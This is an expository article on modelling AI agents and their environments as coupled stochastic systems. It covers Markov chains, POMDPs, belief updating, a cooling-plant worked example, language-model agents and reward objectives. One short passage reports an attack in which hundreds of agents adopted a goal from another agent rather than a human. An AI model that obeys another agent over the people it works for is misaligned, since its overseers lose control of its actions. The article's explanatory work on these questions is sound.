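# Modelling an AI and its environment as coupled stochastic dynamical systems

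## What the model consists of and where it came from

A dynamical system is a mathematical description of something that changes over time. It consists of the conditions the thing can be in and a rule that leads from each condition to the next, and it is stochastic if the rule involves chance. Control engineers model aircraft and power stations this way, biologists model animals, and AI researchers model programs that act, such as a chess engine, a robot's controller, or a language model that runs commands on a computer and reads the results. The AI case has two systems, the agent (the AI) and the environment (whatever the AI acts on), and the output of each is the input of the other.

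The model appeals to people who work on AI safety because it gives words like "goal" and "safe" a definite meaning. A goal is a ranking of the ways the pair's future can unfold, and a safety requirement is a condition on those futures. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, an online post about the mathematics that a theory of agents might need, gives a more basic motive. Optimisation, observation and learning all happen over time, so the theory needs a general formalism for "stuff happening over time".

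### States, transition rules and chance

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a cart driving along a corridor of one-metre cells, the state includes its position, and its battery charge if a low battery slows it down, but not its colour. The *transition rule* gives the next state from the present state and input. If chance plays no part, the rule is an ordinary function, which *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) writes as $f: X \times U \to X$, where $X$ is the set of states and $U$ the set of controls, so the next state is $x' = f(x,u)$.

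A rule of this form has the *Markov property*, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and the input. This is mostly a requirement that the modeller include enough information in the state, rather than a claim about the world. For example, if the cart coasts, its next position depends on its last two positions, so the state must include velocity as well as position.

Memory in the agent causes the same problem. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) describes a robot whose internal condition can pass from "attentive" to "alert", after which it turns left or right with probability one half each. An observer who records only the outside world sees the same surroundings lead to different outcomes, because the next step depends on a longer history stored in the robot. The sequence of world states is therefore not Markov, although the joint sequence of world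 and robot states is. So the model gives the agent an *internal state* (memory, beliefs, parameters), separate from the environment's state. According to the paper on robot brains, the two uses of the word "state" come from different fields: the environment's state resembles the state in control theory, and the agent's internal state resembles the state of a machine in computer science.

In a stochastic system, the transition rule gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single next state. We write $P(x' \mid x, u)$ for the probability of moving to state $x'$ given the current state $x$ and input $u$. Suppose the command "forward" moves the cart one cell with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the wheels spin and it stays put. After two such commands from cell 1, the cart is in cell 3 with probability 0.81, in cell 2 with probability 0.18 and in cell 1 with probability 0.01.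 A Markov chain, the textbook example of a stochastic system, has no input $u$. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* notes that the standard formalisms for change over time are closed, and a theorist has to modify them before an agent can act on the systems they describe.

The same model can also be written as a deterministic rule with a noise input, $x' = f(x, u, w)$, where $w$ is a new random number that the world generates at each step. For the cart, if $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $f$ moves the cart whenever $w$ is below 0.9, the probabilities are the same as before. Computer scientists do much the same when they give a Turing machine an extra tape of coin flips. The first form makes calculations shorter, but the second separates the mechanics from the randomness, which helps an engineer who wants to know the effect of the worst possible $w$ as well as a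 typical one.

### What "stochastic" covers

The 0.1 in the cart example could mean two different things. The wheels may slip at random, one time in ten. Or the modeller may not know whether the corridor's floor is dry or wet. If half of all corridors are dry and half are wet, and the cart never slips on dry floors but slips one time in five on wet ones, the chance that the first command fails is also 0.1.

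The two cases give different probabilities over several steps. If each slip is independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If the uncertainty is about whether the floor is wet, the probability is half of 0.2 to the fifth power, which is 16 times larger. This is because after one slip we know the floor is wet, so the chance of another is 0.2. A modeller who treats ignorance about a lasting fact as fresh noise will therefore get the probability of failure at each step right, but will be badly wrong about long runs of failure, which are usually what a safety analysis is about. The uncertainty about the floor also means that the model is no longer Markov. The fix is again to enlarge the state, this time with the condition of the floor, which the cart cannot see.

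### Observations, actions and policies

An *observation* is the signal, often noisy and partial, that the environment sends to the agent, and an *action* is the signal the agent sends back. The modeller chooses where to put the boundary between the two. In human vision, for example, the modeller may put it where photons strike the receptor molecules of the retina or at the spike trains in the optic nerve (Jaeger, 2020, *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*).

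The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a form common in robotics, in which the policy is a function $\pi: I \to U$ from internal states to motor commands, and a second function updates the internal state from each sensor reading. The policy can also depend on the whole history of observations and actions, in which case the internal state is whatever summary of that history the agent keeps. In an agent built on a language model, the internal state consists of the network's parameters and the text in its working memory, and an observation is a user's message or the output of a command. The policy is random because the program samples its words from a probability distribution.

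A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states, observations and actions over time. In a deterministic model each starting point has exactly one trajectory, while in a stochastic model it has many, each with a probability that depends on the agent's policy.

Two standard versions of the model differ in what the agent can see. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the agent sees the environment's state. In symbols it is

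$$(S, A, P, r),$$

with $S$ the states, $A$ the actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the transition probabilities and $r$ a reward, a number that scores each transition. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations:

$$(S, A, P, r, O, Z),$$

where $O$ is the set of observations and $Z(o \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o$ when the environment has arrived in state $s'$. The cart with random slips and a known position is an MDP. The cart on a floor of unknown wetness is a POMDP, whose state is the pair of position and floor and whose observation is the position alone. There it pays the agent to remember. After one clean step the probability of a wet floor falls from 1/2 to 4/9, and a cart that keeps track of this number can choose its speed accordingly.

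For an MDP the probability of a trajectory is a plain product, with $\mu$ for the probabilities of the starting state:

$$\Pr(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A designer chooses only the factors marked $\pi$. The other factors in the product describe the world, or the designer's beliefs about it, which may be mistaken.

### From Ashby to Beer

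The idea of treating a purposeful creature and its surroundings as one mechanical system is older than most of this notation. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952), a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, asked how a nervous system that obeys physics like any other machine could produce behaviour that suits the animal's needs. Every species, he argued, has *essential variables*, which are closely linked to one another and to survival. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does him no harm, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. On Ashby's account, an observer can find these variables without knowing any biology, by starting members of the species from many different states and seeing which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different.

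Ashby defined survival in terms of trajectories, which he called "lines of behaviour". An animal survives if its trajectory takes no essential variable outside given limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps those variables within their limits. Blood glucose, for example, has to stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and several mechanisms bring it back when it nears either limit. A grown cat behaves adaptively when it moves nearer to a fire that burns low and further from one that burns high, but a kitten that walks into the fire is not yet adapted. The cat's skin temperature depends on both the cat and the fire, so Ashby used "the system" for organism and environment together and regarded the line between them as partly a matter of convenience. A sculptor's chisel, for example, can count as part of the sculptor or as part of the environment.

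Ashby saw that "stays within limits" might be too narrow a criterion for adapted behaviour. It could imply that the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse was the better adapted of the two. *Design for a Brain* leaves the question partly open and turns to simpler animals. That seems fair for a book about the nervous system, but the example is a reason not to treat the criterion as a full account of what an agent ought to do. Ashby's general claims about stability are also too broad. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online note by an admirer, disputes the statement that isolated systems of this kind always move towards equilibrium, since some chaotic systems pass through nearly all the states open to them.

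Meanwhile, engineers and mathematicians were developing ways to compute with states and transitions. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem backwards. It works out how good each final state is, then the best action one step before the end, then two steps before, and so on. The Markov property makes this valid, because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how that state was reached. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman addressed states that can't be observed directly. His filter keeps an estimate of the hidden state and of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both whenever a noisy measurement arrives. The idea that a machine's internal states can be read as beliefs about something outside it goes back to Kalman, according to *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025).

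Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, brought the biological line of work back into artificial intelligence. Beer modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour, and defined the adaptive fit between them as the satisfaction of a given constraint on their joint trajectories. This is more general than Ashby's limits, because a constraint on trajectories can require a rhythm or steady progress as well as require a variable to stay in a range. Walking needs both rhythm and progress, and Beer used the framework first to synthesise a walking behaviour for a legged agent and then to analyse the resulting walker.

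Beer's systems were deterministic differential equations in continuous time, with no noise term. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) studied a later model, a simulated agent that moves sideways under falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. An evolutionary search set the connection strengths of its small neural network. The best agent averaged 97.08% over 10,000 trials, in which only the objects' starting positions were random. The agent always catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because agent, object and network are all symmetrical about the same line and nothing in the equations can tip the agent to one side. Even the slightest noise would break this symmetry, so adding it would change what the agent does as well as making its movements less precise.

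Beer's general definition of a dynamical system did allow the rule of change to be stochastic, and others have added chance to one or both sides of the model. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby's ideas, lets the environment fluctuate while the organism's rule stays deterministic. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) gives both the agent and the environment transition probabilities. Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem for deterministic systems in discrete time and say that how to extend it to the stochastic case is not obvious, so a result proved for deterministic models like Beer's needs a new proof before anyone applies it to an agent that samples its actions.

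### Designing an agent and describing one

Almost anything that changes fits this formalism, including hurricanes and chess engines. Beer concedes in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The modeller has to supply the content, which depends on what the model is for.

One use of the model is to design an agent that will meet a given requirement once it is coupled to a given environment. The other is to describe what an existing agent is doing in its environment. *The dynamics of perception and action* describes people this way as they bounce a ball on a racquet, balance an object or brake a vehicle. Stable solutions of the task appear as states towards which the coupled system moves, and things to avoid appear as states that repel it. Virgo and colleagues cover both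 uses by having an observer mark out a set of good states for the agent and environment together. For a robot's designer, this set is part of a specification, while for a biologist looking at an organism, it is a useful fiction that stands in for knowledge or a hypothesis about how the organism evolved.

The mathematics is the same in both cases. If a robot leaves the set its designer specified, the fault is in the robot, but if an animal leaves the set a biologist ascribed to it, the biologist has probably ascribed the wrong one.

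Safety researchers want both uses because a modern AI system resembles both the robot and the animal. Its developers have a specification, or at least intentions, and they choose the training procedure. But training sets the parameters, much as an evolutionary search set the connections of Beer's agent, and Beer still had to analyse that agent to learn how it told a circle from a diamond. If a trained system departs from the goal its developers wrote down, a designer would conclude that it malfunctioned, while a biologist would consider that it may be working well towards some other goal. These interpretations lead to different repairs.

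## How the agent and the environment update each other

A cooling plant with a simple controller shows how the two halves of the model work together. The plant is normal (N), hot (H) or failed (F). At each step the controller runs it either fast or slow. Running fast turns a normal plant hot with probability 0.2 and makes a hot plant fail with probability 0.1. Running slow returns a hot plant to normal with probability 0.5. Otherwise the plant stays as it is, so a failed plant stays failed. After each step a sensor reads "ok" or "hot" and is right 90% of the time. The controller stores only the last reading, and runs the plant fast after "ok" and slow after "hot".

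### One cycle, step by step

Let $x$ be the environment's state and $m$ the agent's internal state. One cycle takes $(x, m)$ to $(x', m')$ in four steps, each with its own probability rule.

1. The agent acts. The policy $\pi(a \mid m)$ gives the probability of action $a$ when the internal state is $m$. The controller's policy involves no chance, so if $m$ is "ok" it runs the plant fast with probability 1.
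2. The environment moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x, a)$.
3. The new state emits an observation $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid x')$. A hot plant gives the reading "hot" with probability 0.9 and "ok" with probability 0.1.
4. The agent updates its internal state to $m'$ with probability $U(m' \mid m, a, o)$. The controller just replaces the old reading with the new one.

The probability of one particular route through the cycle is the product of these four numbers. Several routes can end in the same pair, so the probability of getting from $(x, m)$ to $(x', m')$ is a sum over the actions and observations that could occur on the way:

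$$K(x', m' \mid x, m) = \sum_{a} \sum_{o} \pi(a \mid m)\, P(x' \mid x, a)\, Z(o \mid x')\, U(m' \mid m, a, o).$$

Suppose the plant is normal and the last reading was "ok", so the controller runs it fast. With probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 the plant stays normal and the sensor reads "ok" again. With probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 it stays normal but the sensor wrongly reads "hot". It heats up unnoticed with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and heats up with a correct "hot" reading with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the whole table, in which each row is a present pair and each column a next one:

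| From \ to | (N, ok) | (N, hot) | (H, ok) | (H, hot) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (N, ok) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| (N, hot) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (H, ok) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| (H, hot) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are six possible pairs, but the table has only one entry for F, because the controller's memory makes no difference once the plant has failed.

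The plant can fail only from (H, ok), where it is hot and the controller has a false "ok" in memory. If the sensor were perfect, a plant that started in (N, ok) would never fail. The plant can't fail while it runs slow, and the controller works as designed, but the two together will eventually fail because one sensor reading in ten is wrong.

### The pair is a Markov chain, and usually neither half is

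The formula for $K$ depends only on the present pair, so the coupled system has the Markov property. It also needs no outside input, because the agent and the environment each take the other's output as input. It is therefore an ordinary Markov chain, and the usual methods apply. For example, multiplying the first row by the whole table gives the probabilities two steps after (N, ok), in column order. They are 0.6714, 0.0746, 0.0252, 0.2268 and 0.002, and the last is the probability that the plant has failed by then.

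The controller's memory is not a Markov chain by itself. Starting from (N, ok), if the next reading is "hot", the chance that the one after it is also "hot" is 0.38. After two "hot" readings in a row, the chance of a third is 0.43. The memory holds "hot" in both cases, but the second reading makes it more likely that the plant is hot. Someone who could see only the memory would therefore predict its next value better from a longer record than from its current value alone.

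With this particular controller, the plant's state forms a Markov chain after the first step, because the controller remembers only one reading and that reading depends only on the plant's present state. A normal plant heats up with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, whatever happened earlier. This would no longer hold if the controller had a slightly longer memory. Suppose it runs the plant slow whenever either of the last two readings was "hot". A plant that has been normal for two steps then heats up with probability of about 0.16. If it was hot one step ago and is normal now, the probability is below 0.02, because the controller is probably still running it slow. The 0.18 in the original case also depends on the controller, and would be 0.2 if the controller always ran the plant fast.

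### The probability of a whole trajectory

The same four rules extend the earlier formula for an MDP's trajectories to the coupled pair. With $\mu$ now for the probabilities of the starting pair,

$$\Pr(\tau) = \mu(x_0, m_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid m_t)\, P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)\, Z(o_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})\, U(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

On the shortest route from (N, ok) to failure, the plant heats up, the sensor misses it, and the hot plant fails while running fast. This route has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, the same as the last entry of the two-step calculation. The designer now chooses $U$ as well as $\pi$, and can sometimes change $Z$ by buying a better sensor. A sensor that was right 99% of the time would reduce the route's probability to 0.0002.

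The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, but engineers don't have to list them all. Because of the Markov property, they can calculate the chance of failure by step 100 with 100 multiplications by the table. When the table is too large to write down, they simulate instead. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), a method for training controllers and checking them statistically, puts all the randomness into a scenario, which consists of a starting state and a complete sequence of disturbances. A deterministic policy has exactly one trajectory in each scenario, so an engineer can rerun an unfavourable scenario with a different controller.

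### Acting in turn or at the same time

In the cycle above, the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent senses the result, all within one step. Virgo and colleagues set up their deterministic version this way, with a different type of machine for each half. The agent is a *Moore machine*, whose output depends only on its state. The environment is a *Mealy machine*, whose output can also depend on the input it has just received. If $r$ is the agent's output rule, $u$ its update rule and $e$ the environment's rule, one step of the coupled system is

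$$(x', o) = e(x, r(m)), \qquad m' = u(m, o).$$

As they point out, a Moore machine isn't especially agent-like, and the two types of machine could swap roles with small changes to the mathematics.

In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, the agent and the environment instead act at the same time. Each responds to what the other currently shows at its boundary, and their next states are independent given the present pair. For the cooling plant, the controller's new memory is therefore a reading of the plant as it was before the step. The row for (N, ok) becomes 0.72, 0.08, 0.18, 0.02 and 0. The two entries for a hot plant have swapped, because a plant that has just heated up is now usually paired with an out-of-date "ok". The chance of failure within two steps rises from 0.002 to 0.018, although the plant, the sensor's accuracy and the policy are unchanged. A modeller who gets the sensor's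 timing wrong by one step can therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of nine.

Either model can represent the other's timing if it has enough states. A modeller who prefers turn-taking can include the plant's previous condition in $x$ and let the sensor read that. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, prove a general result of this sort. They translate systems that sense and act in a single transition into systems with separate sensing and acting states, and back, so that equivalent systems remain equivalent. Their transitions are either possible or impossible, with no probabilities, and coupling two systems keeps only the transitions that both allow. A model of this kind can establish that (N, ok) can lead to F, but it can't estimate how often.

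### A belief as the internal state

A controller that keeps only its last reading throws away useful information. It could instead keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each state of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, sets out the update in two steps. The agent first predicts where its action has taken the environment, before it looks at the new observation:

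$$\bar{b}(x') = \sum_{x} P(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x).$$

It then conditions on the observation, by giving more weight to the states that made it likely and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$b'(x') = \frac{Z(o \mid x')\, \bar{b}(x')}{\sum_{y} Z(o \mid y)\, \bar{b}(y)}.$$

Suppose the controller knows that the plant is normal and runs it fast. The predicted probability that the plant is now hot is 20%. If the sensor then reads "ok", this probability falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. If the sensor reads "hot", the probability rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, which leaves a 31% chance of a false alarm. If the controller responds to the "hot" reading by running the plant slow for a step, the predicted probability becomes 35%. An "ok" reading then lowers it to 5.6%, while another "hot" reading raises it to 83%.

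The plant is therefore twice as likely to be hot after the second of these "ok" readings as after the first. The original controller can't distinguish the two cases, so it runs the plant fast in both. A controller that kept a belief about the plant's state could wait for another "ok" when the probability that the plant was hot was too high.

A belief can serve as the internal state in the cycle. The new belief depends only on the old one, the action and the observation, so $U$ becomes deterministic. Using the belief as the state also restores the Markov property, which the controller's memory lacked. That memory held "hot" after either one or two alarms, although the probability of another alarm was 0.38 after one and 0.43 after two. The corresponding beliefs are 69% and 83%, which give exactly these probabilities. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) calls the belief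 a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to what comes next.

All this assumes that the agent updates with the true $P$ and $Z$. In practice it has to use a world model, which may be wrong. Levine gives the example of a drone that puts a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address. A wrong model can also make an agent overconfident. If the cooling plant's controller assumes that the sensor is right 99% of the time, then after an "ok" following the first fast step, its belief that the plant is hot is 0.25%, when the correct probability is 2.7%. The plant and this mistaken belief still form a Markov chain together, in which the true probabilities determine how the plant changes and what the sensor reads, and the controller uses the wrong ones to update its belief from those readings.

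An agent doesn't need to store probabilities to have a belief in this sense. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a machine that counts how many more times it has seen one signal than another. An observer can consistently interpret this single number as a belief about which of two biases a coin has. Compact summaries like this matter because exact updating requires summing over every state of the environment. That is easy with three states, but an environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states.

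### Histories, machines and behaviour from outside

The most general kind of policy depends on the whole history, and every agent with an internal state has such a policy, even if it remembers very little. Weinstein and colleagues observe that if the agent is deterministic and starts in a fixed state, each sequence of sensor readings takes it along exactly one path and so determines its next action. Conversely, any history-based policy can run on a machine whose internal state is the history itself, although this state grows at every step.

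An agent with limited memory can also do better by acting randomly. Game theorists illustrate this with an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit from a road. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by. A driver who follows a deterministic rule does the same thing at both exits, and so either leaves at the first or never leaves. One who tosses a fair coin at each exit takes the second with probability 1/4, which is the best possible without memory.

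An outside observer sees only a machine's inputs and outputs, so different machines can look the same. A controller that stores its last ten readings but uses only the latest behaves exactly like one that stores only the latest. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) represents this outward behaviour with a *transducer*. A transducer consists of a probability distribution for the next output and a rule that gives, for each possible output and input, another transducer describing the behaviour from then on. Because this definition refers to itself, the paper makes it rigorous with a method for reasoning about infinite objects. A transducer is equivalent to a probability distribution over output sequences for each input sequence, as long as no output depends on later inputs.

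A *stochastic Moore machine* describes the mechanism as well. It has named internal states and may move between them at random, unseen from outside. A transducer has no such hidden randomness, because the observed input and output completely determine the next transducer. In the cooling plant, for example, nobody watching the sensor knows whether the plant is normal or hot, but the history of commands and readings determines the chances of every later reading through the belief calculated above.

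An engineer who wants to inspect or repair an agent needs the machine description, because external tests, however many there are, can only reveal the transducer. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), coupled transducers produce their outputs simultaneously rather than in turn, so the timing question comes up again.

### Continuous time

A real plant doesn't wait for its controller, and for many physical systems the natural description has no separate steps. If $x$ and $m$ are continuous quantities, such as a temperature and a voltage, the coupled system becomes a pair of stochastic differential equations:

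$$dx = f(x, m)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW, \qquad dm = g(m, x)\,dt + \rho(m)\,dV.$$

Over a short time $\Delta t$, the temperature changes by $f\,\Delta t$ plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}$. The voltage changes in the same way, with its own noise, and the pair is again Markov. Without the noise terms, these are coupled equations of the type Beer used for walking agents.

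When the states are discrete, a modeller can shorten the step instead, but has to recalculate the probabilities. A plant that heats up with probability 0.2 in a full step does so with probability about 0.106, not 0.1, in half a step. If the controller also reads its sensor twice as often, it is a different agent, and the whole table changes.

### A language-model agent in the same terms

Papers on AI agents built from language models now routinely use this model. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines such an agent's environment as a stochastic dynamical system and writes it as a POMDP. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace. The environment's state $x$ is the entire workspace, which may include millions of files, service settings and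 logs. Apart from the language model's fixed parameters, the agent's internal state $m$ is its *context*, the text in its working memory, which holds the task, earlier messages and the results of earlier commands. The action is the text the language model samples, perhaps a command to update a customer record. The workspace changes, and the agent observes the updated record, a success message or an error. The software around the language model adds the command and the result to the context, and the cycle repeats.

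A long random process produces each action in this cycle. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token changes the probabilities of the next, so $\pi(a \mid m)$ is a product with one factor for each token of the reply. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, treat the model as a stochastic dynamical system at the token level. Its state is the set of internal activations left by the text so far, and a piece of written reasoning is one sampled trajectory.

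Papers that describe much the same process define its state differently, so a definition from one may not apply to another. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses the context as the state and treats the whole process as an MDP. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a system for training agents, the state is a snapshot of the running agent, and the context is only the part the model observes. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the state combines databases, files and tools with the interaction history, which amounts to the pair $(x, m)$.

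An agent never sees the workspace directly, and its policy depends only on the text in its context. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) therefore treats the conversation history as the state of a new MDP. This works because the full history fixes the probabilities of whatever the agent sees next, but it fails if the context leaves out part of that history. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) writes the internal state as $m = f(h)$, where $h$ is the history and $f$ may cut it short, summarise it or retrieve parts of it. Suppose an agent moved a file 200 steps ago and its summary no longer mentions this. In another run with exactly the same context, the agent may never have moved the file. The same command to open it will then fail in the first run and succeed in the second. The controller that couldn't distinguish one alarm from two had the same problem. The MDP in the MiniMax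 report is therefore only an approximation when an agent's context drops something that still matters.

The papers also draw the boundary of the agent in different places. A program called a harness or scaffold usually sits between the model and its tools, where it builds prompts, manages memory and decides when to call the model again. The MiniMax report counts this program as part of the environment, because it draws the boundary at the point where the model produces text. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the agent's policy into a language model and a scaffold, and leaves only the tools outside. Experimenters can then vary the model and the scaffold separately to see which one accounts for a change in behaviour. Moving the boundary leaves the probabilities of the trajectories unchanged, but it can affect who is blamed for a failure.

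The mapping doesn't describe how the workspace will respond, which depends on other programs and on people. Nobody could write out a table like the cooling plant's either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens allow 10 to the power 500,000 possible contexts. Researchers have to sample trajectories instead. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, for example, is about how far an agent's possible continuations from one history differ in meaning. Sampling is much less informative about rare behaviour than about common behaviour. A failure that happens once in a thousand runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred. Turn-taking is also a simplification, because a colleague can edit the customer record while the model is still writing its command.

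When several agents work together, each one's environment includes the internal states of the others. Levine mentions the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of agents adopted a goal that came from another agent rather than a human. One agent's action was an observation for the rest that changed what they did next.

The order in which agents hear from each other can also matter. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles judge 5,760 invented credit applications one after another, in all 24 possible orders. With a small model of 3 billion parameters, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending only on the order. This effect disappeared when the agents voted separately and a judge combined the votes, as one would expect if no agent reads another's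 answer. The rest of the paper's title denies that safety depends on model scale, which is more than the results support. With separate votes, the small model approved about 98% of all applicants, while a 70-billion-parameter model still approved fewer of those with poor credit. The tests used models from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

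## Writing goals as objectives over future trajectories

With the policy fixed, the coupled model gives every trajectory a probability, but it doesn't rank them from better to worse. Suppose the owner of the cooling plant earns 2 for every fast step, 1 for every slow step and nothing once the plant has failed. Running the plant fast earns more now but risks all later earnings. To choose a controller, the owner needs an *objective*, a rule that ranks policies by the trajectories they make likely.

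### Utility over whole trajectories

A very general way to write an objective is to give each trajectory $\tau$ a number $u(\tau)$, called its utility, and choose the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \text{ under } \pi)\, u(\tau).$$

The utility can depend on anything in the trajectory, such as the order of events, the worst moment or how it ends. But the formula uses only the average utility over possible trajectories, and an owner might prefer to judge a controller by its median or worst result.

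John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 gives the conditions under which the average is enough. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the outcomes are trajectories, as Levine suggests, every policy is a lottery. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
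- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function $u$ such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected value of $u$. An owner who looks only at the worst possible result violates continuity, because any chance of C, however small, makes a mixture as bad as C.

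The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, ending up with what it started with and less money. This is a good argument for transitivity, but it gives little support to the other axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that completeness rules out having no preference at all, which differs from being equally happy with either option. Someone asked to weigh justice against mercy, for example, might be unable either to rank them or to call them equal.

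The theorem fixes $u$ only up to a change of scale and zero point, so $au + b$ with $a > 0$ represents the same preferences. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole set of rewards encodes.

### From utilities to rewards

Nobody can list a utility for every possible trajectory, so designers usually build the utility from rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues show that this is always possible if the reward can depend on the past. They define the reward for a step as the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of an empty one.

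A Markov reward function can't look back like this, because it scores each transition without knowing what came before. For it to be enough, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Suppose the same step comes before two different futures. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between the futures to change by a factor $\gamma$ that depends only on the step, and not on the futures. The utility then has the form

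$$u(\text{step, then rest}) = r(\text{step}) + \gamma(\text{step})\, u(\text{rest}).$$

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) requires a further additivity axiom for a sum of rewards without such a factor. Some reasonable goals meet none of these conditions.

Rewards are also less flexible than utilities. Adding a constant to $u$ does not change which policy is best, but adding a constant to the reward for every step before failure can reverse the goal. If the owner subtracted 3 from each of these rewards, a fast step would earn −1, a slow step would earn −2, and a failed plant would still earn 0. Over a long period, the best policy would then be to break the plant as soon as possible.

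### The common forms

Most objectives used in practice have one of five forms. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $G$ is a set of successful states, and $g$ is a probability distribution over observations.

| Form | What the agent maximises | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon sum | $E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$ | Everything after step $T$ |
| Discounted sum | $E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$ | Nearly everything far in the future |
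| Long-run average | $\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$ | Anything that happens in a limited period |
| Chance of success | $\Pr(x_t \in G \text{ for some } t)$ | How long success takes, and what it costs |
| Preferred observations | $E\left[\sum_t \log g(o_t)\right]$ plus expected information | Anything that the observations don't show |

The sum of rewards along one trajectory, discounted or not, is the *return*. The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the return finite when the process never ends. Murphy (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting also amounts to assuming the process ends at each step with probability $1 - \gamma$. A factor of 0.99 therefore suits an agent expected to run for about 100 steps.

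Murphy uses a row of cells to show how discounting affects an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the cell next to the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can step away from the goal and still get there later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest path is best. An undiscounted probability of success, like the return with $\gamma = 1$, doesn't depend on how long success takes. The cart from the first section would reach the end of its corridor with probability 1 even if it moved only once a day.

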